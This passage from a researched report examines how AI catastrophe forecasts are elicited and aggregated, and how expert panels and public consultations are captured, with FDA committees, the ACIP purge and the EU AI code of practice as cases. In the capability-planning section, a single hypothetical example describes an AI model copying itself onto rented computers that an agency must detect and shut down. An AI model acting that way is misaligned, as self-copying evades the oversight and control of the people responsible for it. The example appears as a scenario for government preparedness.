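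Correlation between the risks can greatly lower the probability of at least one catastrophe. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a reckless race between developers, and each of the 18 risks has a 42% chance of causing a catastrophe if the race happens and a 2% chance if it doesn't. Every risk still has an overall chance of 10%, but the probability of at least one catastrophe falls from 85% to about 44%. The categories also overlap. If AI helped someone build a biological weapon, the attack would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and participants might have counted it twice.

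However closely the risks are linked, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one, which is 21.5%. That is still very high for a five-year period, and correlation can't explain it.

The financial threshold probably explains part of it. The researchers raised it from $10 billion after a trial run because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Ordinary harms could still reach the new threshold. For example, AI-assisted fraud costing $25 billion a year would total $125 billion if a participant added up five years of losses. The tournament's definition of a catastrophe required about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the difference in definitions makes it hard to tell how much the two sets of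 forecasters really disagree.

The method of averaging also affects the results. The tournament reported medians, while the Delphi study reported means, which a few very high estimates can pull upwards. If nine participants say 5% and one says 60%, the median is 5% but the mean is 10.5%, which puts the risk above the 10% line. The Delphi participants disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were, so reporting means instead of medians could have changed the study's results substantially.

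Some participants nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and only 20% of them completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Participants also all rated the risks in their own specialism, which may especially concern them. When participants chose their three greatest worries from the whole list, overreliance on AI came eighth, although specialists in that subject had ranked it only 20th for severity. Weapons and cyberattacks came near the top both times, so the study is better evidence that specialists take those dangers seriously than that the chance of a catastrophe is 21%.

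### How structured elicitation reduces error

Both the tournament and the Delphi study collected private answers before participants saw one another's. In an ordinary committee, the chair or the most famous member may speak first, and others may adjust their estimates to match. Anonymous answers make it harder to defer to status.

Between rounds of the Delphi study, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings, summaries of the arguments and the original comments without names, so they could revise their answers. This can remove disagreements caused by misunderstanding the question while leaving real ones. But a traditional Delphi study has no open conversation, so a participant can't easily ask someone to explain a strange answer.

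The IDEA protocol allows that conversation. Ecologists developed it for questions such as how fast a species is declining, and Beard and colleagues credit conservation biologists with important innovations in structured elicitation. The name stands for four steps:

- Investigate. Each participant studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then says how likely the true value is to fall within that range. Starting with the extremes counters overconfidence, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.
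- Discuss. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and members compare evidence and clear up ambiguous wording. They don't have to agree.
- Estimate. Everyone answers again in private.
- Aggregate. The organiser averages the second answers.

Suppose five specialists estimate how many hospitals ransomware will shut down next year, and their best guesses are 5, 10, 12, 15 and 200. The average is about 48. During discussion, the group learns that the fifth specialist was counting every hospital that would lose its email for an hour. After they agree on a definition, that specialist answers 20 and the others keep their first answers, so the average falls to about 12. Without the discussion, one misunderstanding would have made the average about four times as high.

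Both procedures only combine participants' judgments, so they do not remove errors that come from shared evidence or make up for a badly chosen group.

The choice of people may matter more than the choice of system. *Crowd Prediction Systems* used data from a large, multiyear forecasting competition to compare prediction markets with team-based polls, in which people discuss a question and state their probabilities directly. The two systems were statistically tied, but small crowds of elite forecasters beat larger crowds of less accomplished ones in both systems.

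### Metaculus and the institute's expert panel

Metaculus is the best-known open forecasting platform. Anyone can join, make forecasts and revise them, and the site combines the answers into a community prediction. It also runs contests between AI forecasting bots and a small group of professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside papers, blogs and benchmarks, finds that the professionals still outperform the bots, which are close to matching the community prediction.

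This evidence favours a small group over an open crowd when the group's members are chosen for their forecasting scores rather than their job titles. Organisers could find the best forecasters only because many people were free to try. Superforecasters emerged in the same way. Open entry followed by selection on results is therefore an alternative to both open platforms and small expert groups, at least for questions whose answers are soon known.

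The same synthesis gives a reason for caution about using scores from ordinary questions to choose who should judge extreme risks. Among the winning bots of autumn 2025, capping predictions at a maximum and minimum was the practice most closely associated with better results. On ordinary questions, a cap protects a bot from heavy penalties when it is confident but wrong. But a bot that never went below 1% would forecast 1% for both a one-in-a-million risk and a one-in-200 risk.

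The Forecasting Research Institute has set up a panel that it surveys repeatedly about AI. Its members include AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. One survey asked when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' results on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in how people read such results, but here it quotes the institute directly.

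Those dates may already look late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that the best systems now perform about as well as the superforecasters' 2024 median, though the margins of error are wide and the results could shift as more questions resolve. Superforecasters were the group most sceptical of AI progress in 2022, but this time they expected the fastest progress, so a group's past bias isn't a reliable guide to its future bias.

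A good record on everyday questions doesn't make a platform's estimates of extinction risk reliable. *Is it so much to ask* reports finding no combined forecast of existential risk to rely on, although its writer normally adopts whatever figure Metaculus or the prediction market Manifold gives. Markets have particular trouble with this subject because nobody would be alive to collect on a contract that pays out if humanity dies. Metaculus doesn't depend on money, and in 2021 its users put the chance that a biological disaster would kill more than 95% of humanity by 2100 at 0.17%. This lies between the tournament's figures for extinction, 1.01% from experts and 0.012% from superforecasters, but that doesn't make it accurate.

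### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Even when a forecast is eventually scored, the score may show very little about who forecast better. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, the tournament's experts, who gave a 20% chance, will have a Brier score of 0.04, and the superforecasters, who gave 9%, will have a better score of 0.0081. But if the true chance was 20%, as the experts estimated, the superforecasters would still score better four times out of five.

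Researchers would need many cases to tell such estimates apart. If they could observe planets like Earth, each with the same chance of extinction over a century, they would need to see 49 of them survive before they could reject an estimate of 6% at the usual 5% significance level. They have only one planet to observe, and nobody would be left to check the estimates if extinction happened.

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. Researchers can then check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about the rest of the century from less accurate forecasters. Some of the questions concern the spread and effects of AI, so the results will be more informative than test scores. However, the debate between the sceptics and the concerned group suggests that few people will change their minds because of any single answer, and a government deciding about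 AI today can't wait for all the answers.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) conclude that governments should rely less on ranking risks by likelihood. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the government's preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. Britain's security risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or seem likely to occur less than once in 100,000 years, so an expert's estimate can determine whether anyone prepares for a risk.

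They would instead assemble a deliberately varied set of scenarios and ask what a government would need to be able to do in each. If an AI model copied itself onto rented computers, for example, someone would have to notice, and some agency would need the legal power to shut the computers down. Planners could then favour abilities that help in many scenarios, regardless of which scenario they consider most likely. In a pilot covering 13 of 65 such abilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the researchers tried. The researchers rated the abilities themselves, with at most two ratings for each, and they describe the ranking as provisional. Their method avoids probabilities, but someone must still judge which scenarios to include and whether a given power would work, and those judgments are also hard to check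 before a crisis.

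## How small expert groups are captured or compromised

When nobody can check an estimate before a crisis, it matters whether the people who made it were free to say what they thought. An expert group that favors some interest can publish careful, well-argued reports for years before anyone notices the bias. Outsiders can find out who chose the members, who pays them and where they get their information. But specialists also agree with companies and governments because the evidence supports them, and from outside this can look the same as bias.

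A hypothetical panel of 13 specialists decides whether companies may release AI models that are good at finding software flaws. An interested party could influence it in six main ways.

### Six routes

The simplest way to capture a small expert group is to control its appointments, because whoever picks the members can choose people who already hold the convenient opinion. A minister who wants quick AI releases could appoint specialists who have long argued that fears of AI hacking are overblown. All 13 members would then vote sincerely, without being bribed. Outsiders might notice that some members have weak qualifications, or that the panel's conclusions changed when its membership did, although the evidence stayed the same.

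Funding can go to individual members, as consulting fees, shares or research grants, or to a whole institution. Drug companies provided 75% of the US Food and Drug Administration's budget for scientific reviews of branded and generic drugs in 2017, up from 27% in 1993, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. If fees affect judgment, a member who takes money from one company should favour its products more often than unpaid colleagues who saw the same evidence. But the same pattern could arise without any such effect, because companies like to hire specialists who already admire their products.

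An adviser's past jobs are usually easy to find on a CV, but nobody can tell at the time of a vote whether the adviser hopes to work for a company later. The same article reports that 66 of 107 physicians who had advised the FDA on drug approvals later received payments from drug companies, and that 15 of 55 FDA reviewers in cancer and blood diseases went on to work or consult for industry. These figures don't show what anyone hoped for when they gave their advice, and companies have good reasons to hire people who know the field. It would be more revealing to check whether the advisers who later received money had been more favourable than those who didn't.

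A panel can also depend on the regulated company for information. If a company runs 40 safety tests and submits only the 30 reassuring ones, 13 honest members may well approve a dangerous model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and resources are concentrated in few hands. Policymakers who recognise how little they know then turn to the companies for help. European Union law makes companies mainly responsible for assessing the risks of their own AI systems. Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues say in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) that this leaves the process vulnerable to capture. Warning signs include errors that nearly always favour the company and reports that rely on its summaries. If the panel is right to agree with the company, independent testers who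 repeat the work should reach the same conclusion.

Of the ways a group can be compromised, a shared outlook is the hardest to detect, because the members really do agree. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a National Academies chapter on the FDA's advisers, treats "intellectual bias", meaning a member's strong prior conviction, as a separate problem from financial conflict. A financial form would not reveal it. Thirteen computer scientists from the same three laboratories might all assume that defenders will patch their software quickly, while hospital technicians know that many don't. Agreement is stronger evidence when specialists with different training reach it separately.

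Finally, someone with power over the members can dismiss or threaten them. Outsiders may see people leave soon after unwelcome findings, or a panel reverse itself without new evidence. Often they will see nothing, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Unlike members who share an outlook, threatened members know they are saying something they don't believe, so a secret ballot or an interview after retirement might reveal their real views.

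### A panel of thirteen

A simple model shows how much protection the size of a panel provides. Suppose each of the 13 members has a 10% chance of being compromised, and that one member's being compromised doesn't make it more likely that another is. The panel decides by majority, so an outsider who wants to control it needs seven votes. There are 1,716 possible sets of seven members, and the chance that exactly seven are compromised is:

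1,716 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.00009

Adding the much smaller chances of eight or more brings the total to about 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

If the panel must be unanimous, however, one compromised member is enough to block a decision, and the chance that there is at least one is 1 − 0.9¹³, or about 75%. Who benefits depends on what happens when the panel can't agree. If a release needs all 13 votes, a rival company could stop it by compromising one member. If the panel needs all 13 votes to prevent a release, the developer could compromise one member to make sure it goes ahead.

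Even under majority voting, a compromised minority can decide close questions. Suppose three members are compromised and each of the ten honest members is equally likely to vote either way. The outsider needs only four of the ten honest votes and will win about 83% of the time, compared with 50% if no members were compromised. The chance that three or more of the 13 are compromised is about 13%, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 understates the risk when honest specialists are divided.

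| Situation | Chance |
|---|---|
| At least seven of 13 members compromised | 0.01% |
| At least three compromised | 13% |
| At least one compromised | 75% |
| All 13 chosen by one authority that has a 10% chance of being captured | 10% |

The last row drops the assumption that members are compromised independently. If one minister appoints everyone, an outsider can capture the panel by capturing the minister, which is about a thousand times more likely than seven separate compromises. Enlarging the panel to 101 members would make no difference. A similar problem arises if seven of the members depend on the same research funder. The 10% figures are invented, but the comparison shows that a panel's safety depends much more on how many separate people an outsider would have to influence than on how many seats it has.

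### Payments and votes on drug committees

The FDA's advisory committees provide some of the best evidence on whether funding influences experts. Members declare their financial interests and then vote on particular products, though the FDA makes the final decision. Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug committees at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to compare the votes of members with different financial ties to the company whose drug was under review.

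Members whose only ties were to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as members with no ties. Those who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor had 4.97 times the odds. The New York Times' *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives the equivalent probabilities of voting for the sponsor as 52% for members overall, 63% for those with ties only to the sponsor, and 84% for those on its advisory boards.

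FDA advisory committee members with financial ties to both the sponsor and its competitors didn't vote noticeably differently from members with no ties. A specialist who works for five companies may have little reason to please any one of them. Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) notes that two earlier studies found no statistically significant relationship between financial conflicts and voting, and that Pham-Kanter's much larger data set let her detect patterns they had missed.

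The study doesn't show that payments changed anyone's mind. A company planning an advisory board will naturally invite doctors who think its drug is promising, and those doctors might have voted for it without the fee. This could explain much of the 84%. An experiment that assigned fees at random would show whether they change votes, but regulators are unlikely to allow one.

Biased votes also do not necessarily change a committee's decision. In a committee of 13, one member's vote changes the outcome only when the other 12 split evenly. If those 12 voted independently, each with a 52% chance of supporting the sponsor, they would split evenly about 22% of the time. Raising the remaining member's chance of supporting the sponsor from 52% to 63% would make approval only about 2.5 percentage points more likely.

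Studies of outcomes fit this calculation. Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004 and, as Pink Sheet reported, found only a weak link between conflicts and votes. Excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the results. Joseph Golec and James Cooper compared committees' decisions with share prices, assuming that investors who see nearly the same evidence can predict an unbiased vote. Gaffney (2015) reports in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* that committees with conflicted members made up most of their sample but produced only 42% of the approvals that surprised the market. Gaffney also notes that the study didn't track which drugs later proved unsafe. If investors expected conflicted committees to be lenient, share prices would already have reflected the bias.

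In *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether conflicts of interest affect members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

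A tie to a single company is a good reason to examine a committee member's vote closely, but the evidence doesn't justify assuming that a committee with such members has reached the wrong answer.

### The American vaccine committee

Drug committees show how influence might work through individual members. One official can also control every seat, as in the recent history of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Insurers and some states rely on its advice to decide what to cover.

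In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had campaigned against vaccines, removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine panel and appointed replacements. He had called the previous members a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas" (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, 2026, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*). Medical groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics went to court.

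On 16 March 2026, Judge Brian Murphy concluded that Kennedy had not complied with a law that requires advisory committees to be balanced. He found that only six of the 15 members then serving appeared to have any meaningful experience with vaccines. He temporarily blocked 13 appointees and set aside the new committee's votes, which included weaker recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on Covid-19 vaccines. He also blocked the CDC's January cut in the number of routine childhood vaccinations, which the committee had not voted on.

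The government appealed only against the decision on the 13 appointees. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 6 October 2026, the government's lawyer argued that the committee couldn't meet because the courts might block any new members too. Some of the appeal judges were concerned that Murphy had not explained why he could block the appointees. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri defends the removal of the old members, whom he considers too keen on promoting vaccines, but says the health department could have appointed a new committee at any time. *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (tdefender, 2026) reports that the department asked for nominations later in October, while the appeal was still pending. The newsletter's publisher had tried to join the lawsuit.

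Kennedy accuses the former committee members of being captured by industry money, and his opponents accuse him of capturing the committee by controlling appointments. Researchers could examine Kennedy's charge with the kind of test Pham-Kanter used, checking whether members with ties to one vaccine manufacturer had favoured its products more than their colleagues did. Because he dismissed everyone at once, he did not have to show which members were biased. The charge against Kennedy rests on the new members' qualifications and the way he chose them. When one official replaces every member and the policy then moves towards that official's known views, outsiders have little reason to treat the result as independent advice, even though the new committee might be right to change a recommendation.

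The court's remedy has also done harm. ACIP has not met since December 2025. The FDA approved a new flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026, but without an ACIP recommendation, most private insurers don't have to cover it in full. One 63-year-old with asthma had to pay $40 for it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) explains that if a recommendation came in January 2027, mandatory coverage under many plans might not begin until January 2029. A group that benefits from inaction can therefore get what it wants by disabling a panel, without controlling any of its votes.

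### Who pays AI-risk specialists

AI specialists rarely cast recorded votes on particular products, so researchers can't easily repeat Pham-Kanter's study for AI. A 2024 interview study by Kevin Wei and colleagues, cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), examined regulatory capture in AI governance. Interviews can identify routes of influence, but they record what people have noticed or suspect, so they can't show how often a payment or a job offer changed someone's advice.

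Critics of industry say that many of the people who understand advanced models best work for the companies that build them or receive money from them, and may play down dangers that would delay a product. But excluding these people could leave a panel without anyone who had seen the latest systems before release. Companies' interests also differ. A large developer might support strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, so an industry-funded specialist who calls for regulation isn't necessarily acting against the funder's interests. Bias is much easier to look for on drug committees, where the sponsor always wants approval.

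Critics of philanthropists say that a few wealthy donors with similar beliefs decide which risks receive attention. Cremer and Kemp list some of the donations that built the field. The Future of Life Institute began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later started a $25 million AI safety programme with support from Vitalik Buterin, another billionaire. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded the Cambridge institute where Kemp worked. Open Philanthropy gave more than $14 million to the Oxford institute where Cremer worked, and $55 million to set up the Centre for Security and Emerging Technology. These figures run only to December 2021, so they don't show who funds the field now.

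A researcher whose salary depends on concern about AI might hesitate to conclude that the danger is small, and an AI company's employee might hesitate to conclude that it is large. Cremer and Kemp published their criticism of the field while working at institutes funded by these donors, so dissent was possible, but the attempts to stop their paper suggest it wasn't easy.

Another reply is that the belief may have come before the money. People who were already worried about AI founded institutes and looked for donors who agreed with them. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts had closer links to effective altruism than the superforecasters did, and were more worried about extinction. One would expect this if a shared outlook had biased the experts' estimates, but also if people who had correctly noticed a danger had then sought each other out.

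Together, the two charges are a good reason not to fill a panel from either source alone, though neither shows that an estimate is wrong. If a 13-person panel had seven members from AI companies and six from institutes that share one donor, its members would have only two main sources of funding.

### Disclosure and recusal

The usual remedies for financial conflicts are disclosure, in which members declare their interests, and recusal, in which a conflicted member stays out of a decision. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how the FDA uses both. Members fill in a confidential form before each meeting. If FDA staff find a conflict, they can exclude the member, or grant a waiver if the committee needs the member's expertise or the interest is too small to matter.

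GAO examined 17 meetings on opioid drugs between 2018 and 2025, with an average of about 29 invited members. Across roughly 490 invitations, conflicts of interest led to 15 recusals and one waiver. The FDA also let members take part seven times despite relationships that might have made them look biased. GAO couldn't tell the public exactly which relationships the FDA allows, because the FDA still hadn't finished guidance that a law had required more than 13 years earlier.

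Disclosure also depends on how the form is designed. FDA committees include representatives of patients and consumers, who are less likely to have personal financial ties to drug companies. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, at least one such representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies, and at 11% the group received money from the sponsor itself. Representatives often didn't mention these groups at the meetings. The section of the disclosure form that covers such ties, "Other Involvements", makes up about 2% of the form. Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether the ties affected votes, but their results show that lay members aren't necessarily independent of industry.

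People are poor judges of their own bias, so it is unwise to let members decide for themselves whether to withdraw. The New York Times describes a survey of radiation oncologists in which only 5% thought gifts might affect them, while a third thought gifts would affect their colleagues.

### The expertise lost by exclusion

Stricter recusal rules can remove the people who know most. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) scored 124 members on their publications, citations and years of experience. Members with waivers for financial conflicts averaged 0.40 on this index, compared with 0.31 for members without waivers. The researchers then looked for replacements for 17 conflicted members and found 70 people with comparable scores. Many of the 70 would probably have needed waivers too, because drug companies and regulators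 want to hire the same specialists. The researchers didn't ask any of them whether they would serve, and called the prospect of a conflict-free panel "speculative".

Susan Wood and Jillian Mador disagreed, concluding in an analysis reported by Medical Xpress (2013) that there were plenty of qualified scientists without industry ties. Both findings may be true, since a scientist can be well qualified without being among the most cited in the field. Publication counts measure success in research, which isn't quite the same as skill in judging whether a drug is safe.

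Evidence from a case where conflicted specialists were actually excluded supports the more cautious view. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, studied an act of Congress that in effect kept these specialists off the committees. Members' average expertise fell sharply, and votes for approval rose. If industry ties had been producing unjustified approvals, reformers would have expected fewer votes for approval. One possible explanation is that less expert members were less likely to notice a drug's flaws.

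Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found a similar trade-off among scientists who review grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers were better informed about projects in their own area and also more biased about them. The benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. The balance might be different for a global risk panel, because a biased judgment about a pandemic or an AI model could do much more harm than a poorly chosen grant.

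A panel would lose less expertise if it excluded only people with the most worrying conflicts. Pham-Kanter's results suggest being strictest with people who advise only the sponsor, and she warned in Relias Media that "not all ties are alike". A panel can also let conflicted specialists answer questions without voting, as some FDA waivers have allowed. On the AI panel, the developer's engineers could explain how they ran a test and then leave before the 13 members discussed it. The engineers might still mislead the panel, but other specialists could challenge their answers.

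### Protecting appointments and dissent

Disclosure and recusal don't prevent a captured appointing authority from choosing people who have no financial conflicts but hold the opinions it wants. Dividing the appointments among several bodies helps more. Suppose three bodies each choose three members of a 13-member group, and two others each choose two. An outsider would need to capture at least three bodies to control a majority of seven seats. If each body has an independent 10% chance of being captured, the risk of a captured majority is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single appointing body. The risk stays close to 10% if the same president controls all five bodies. Dividing appointments may also lead members to see themselves as delegates of whoever appointed them, which would make them less likely to change their minds honestly.

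Staggered terms slow a takeover. If three or four of the 13 seats come up each year, a captured authority needs two or three rounds of appointments to gain a majority, and an election or a court case might intervene. But the dismissal of all 17 ACIP members shows that this works only if there are also limits on removing members early. Members of FDA committees serve for up to four years, but GAO notes that the health secretary or the head of the FDA can remove them sooner.

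Selecting experts by lot prevents an official from choosing convenient people, as long as the official doesn't also decide who qualifies. A lottery reproduces whatever biases the pool has. If 60% of qualified AI specialists had worked for AI companies, a random panel of 13 would have a majority of former company employees about 77% of the time. An organiser could instead draw a fixed number from each background, but somebody would have to decide how many to draw from each.

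All three protections help in a simple model, but the model doesn't show how well they work in practice. A captured authority may get around them in ways the model leaves out, such as cutting the panel's budget.

Published dissents let outsiders see where members disagreed and check the minority's reasons. Named votes also make studies like Pham-Kanter's possible. But they also let a company check that a member it paid voted as agreed, and they show a minister whom to dismiss. A panel could publish the minority's reasoning without names, which would protect dissenters but prevent anyone from comparing members' votes with the payments they received.

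## How open participation is captured or manipulated

Opening an assessment to the public blocks the easiest route to capture, because a minister who can appoint all 13 members of an expert panel can't choose who joins an open platform. But a company or campaign can still bring in more supporters than its opponents, invent supporters, or bypass the platform and lobby the people who write the final text. A platform can also become unrepresentative without anyone trying to influence it, because some people are much more likely than others to take part.

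### Who takes part

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake per member often outdoes a large group with more at stake in total. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each and save ten million people $20 each. The public would gain $200 million, twice what the companies would lose. Each company has good reason to spend a million dollars fighting the rule, but few people will spend an evening reading a draft regulation to save $20. They will also get the $20 anyway if others do the work.

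Self-selection can distort the result even when nobody organises a campaign. Suppose a million people hear about a consultation. One in ten strongly opposes the proposal, and 2% of these opponents reply. The other 900,000 mildly support it, and 0.1% of them reply. The organisers receive 2,000 replies against and 900 in favour, so a proposal that 90% of people support appears to face 69% opposition.

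US federal agencies have long published proposed rules, invited comments from anyone and responded to the significant ones before finalising the rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments that 44 agencies received between 2016 and 2026, and used AI models to sort the claims in them. Industry focused on economic issues in 63% of its claims, and law firms focused on legal issues in 67% of theirs. Individuals spread their claims across the environment, health, fairness and many other issues.

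Agencies have to weigh costs and defend their rules in court, so they can't easily ignore economic and legal arguments. Spangher and colleagues consider the pattern in how different groups argue evidence of "information capture", a legal scholar's term for well-resourced participants dominating by making arguments that agencies must address. But the pattern doesn't show that agencies accept industry's proposals more often than other people's.

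Good drafting seems to help commenters influence rules. Among comments that the researchers matched to a provision the agency later changed, 11% had their wording taken directly into the final rule. For comments matched to entirely new provisions, the figure was 26%. People who checked a sample of these cases agreed with the AI model's label 80% of the time. A participant who can pay lawyers to write precise replacement text therefore has an advantage, even if every comment gets a fair reading.

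### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators added these duties late and left them fairly vague, so the Act called for a code of practice to fill in the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), signatories get a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must prove that their own methods work equally well.

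The drafting combined a small expert group with a large consultation. In September 2024, the Commission appointed 13 experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The experts wrote the drafts, and about 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society commented on them. The second draft appeared in December 2024, the third in March 2025 and the final version in July 2025, about two months late.

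Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, investigated the process by interviewing insiders and reading confidential lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model providers attended special workshops with the chairs. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the invited providers. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend, and insiders said the organisers never sent them the promised minutes.

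These other organisations took part in working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and officials normally considered the top ten. During meetings, participants needed permission to speak and could react with emojis but not write comments. Sometimes the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before the organisers shared the document under discussion. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

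Some of these rules made collective action harder. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up to find allies. Large companies already knew one another and had staff to follow every draft. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

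The campaigners also objected to the consultants the Commission had hired to help run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model providers. The think tank's corporate members, which paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could compromise the consultants' work.

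### Complaints from both sides

Companies thought the process was biased against them. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. A lobby paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, called the draft overly prescriptive and said that members of civil society led the working groups. Google was right about the headcount, but that matters little if participants can't speak and the chairs meet the companies separately.

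The Commission denied the campaigners' charge. A spokesperson quoted in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with workshops that only providers could attend. The Commission could have defended itself better by citing the AI Act, which, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out, gives providers a leading role in drafting the code and everyone else a supporting one. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, since the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society.

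In June 2025, the two groups took their complaint about the consultants to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports their claim that the Commission had not responded to them. In a 2020 precedent, the Ombudsman concluded that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" about conflicts of interest before hiring the asset manager BlackRock to study banking supervision, according to Agence Europe's *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*.

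The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three AI inquiries that the Ombudsman later had open. One concerned possible gaps between the AI Act and the code, but none concerned the consultants. The Ombudsman may have rejected the complaint, resolved it or never opened an inquiry.

### Whether companies changed the text

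The third draft was weaker than the second on several points that companies had lobbied about.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which signatories must assess | An optional risk, to check only if it is reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities |
| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Carry out due diligence | Make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information |
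| Uses of the model that infringe copyright | Prohibit them | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

The evidence that companies influenced the drafters is strongest for the risk of discrimination. Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for this risk to become optional, and the third draft made that change. But the drafters could have made it for other reasons. Companies probably asked for many changes, and a campaign group will naturally report the ones they got. A fairer test would compare the share of requests that the drafters accepted from providers with the share they accepted from civil society.

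Another explanation is the political climate. The Commission had become much keener to cut red tape, and EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes how this left the code in a difficult position. The US government also pressed the Commission to weaken the code. A letter from the US mission became public only in late April, after the third draft, but Vice President JD Vance had already attacked European AI regulation in February.

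Even if the companies did change the text, they may have done so outside the special workshops. Google and Microsoft had sent their lobby papers to the governments of EU member states, whose representatives had to approve the code. They could have done this even if every participant had the same access to the chairs.

Providers could also threaten not to sign. Officials wanted famous signatories as proof that the code was a success, which Nemitz and Oueslati argue gave companies leverage. The thousand participants could not make a company sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission should have worried less, because it could give the code official force without the companies' consent, perhaps in a stricter version. They also say that a few US companies received exclusive access to the latest text near the end.

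Twenty-four providers signed the final code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta refused, but it had announced this in February, months before the text was final, so its refusal doesn't show that the final code was strict. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that providers had won "important concessions", though he also said that he and his colleagues had secured protections for fundamental rights and copyright in the final draft.

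The record clearly shows that access was unequal. Judging by the same record, companies probably influenced the passages on discrimination and copyright, but it can't show how much of that influence came from their special role in the drafting.

### Millions of false names

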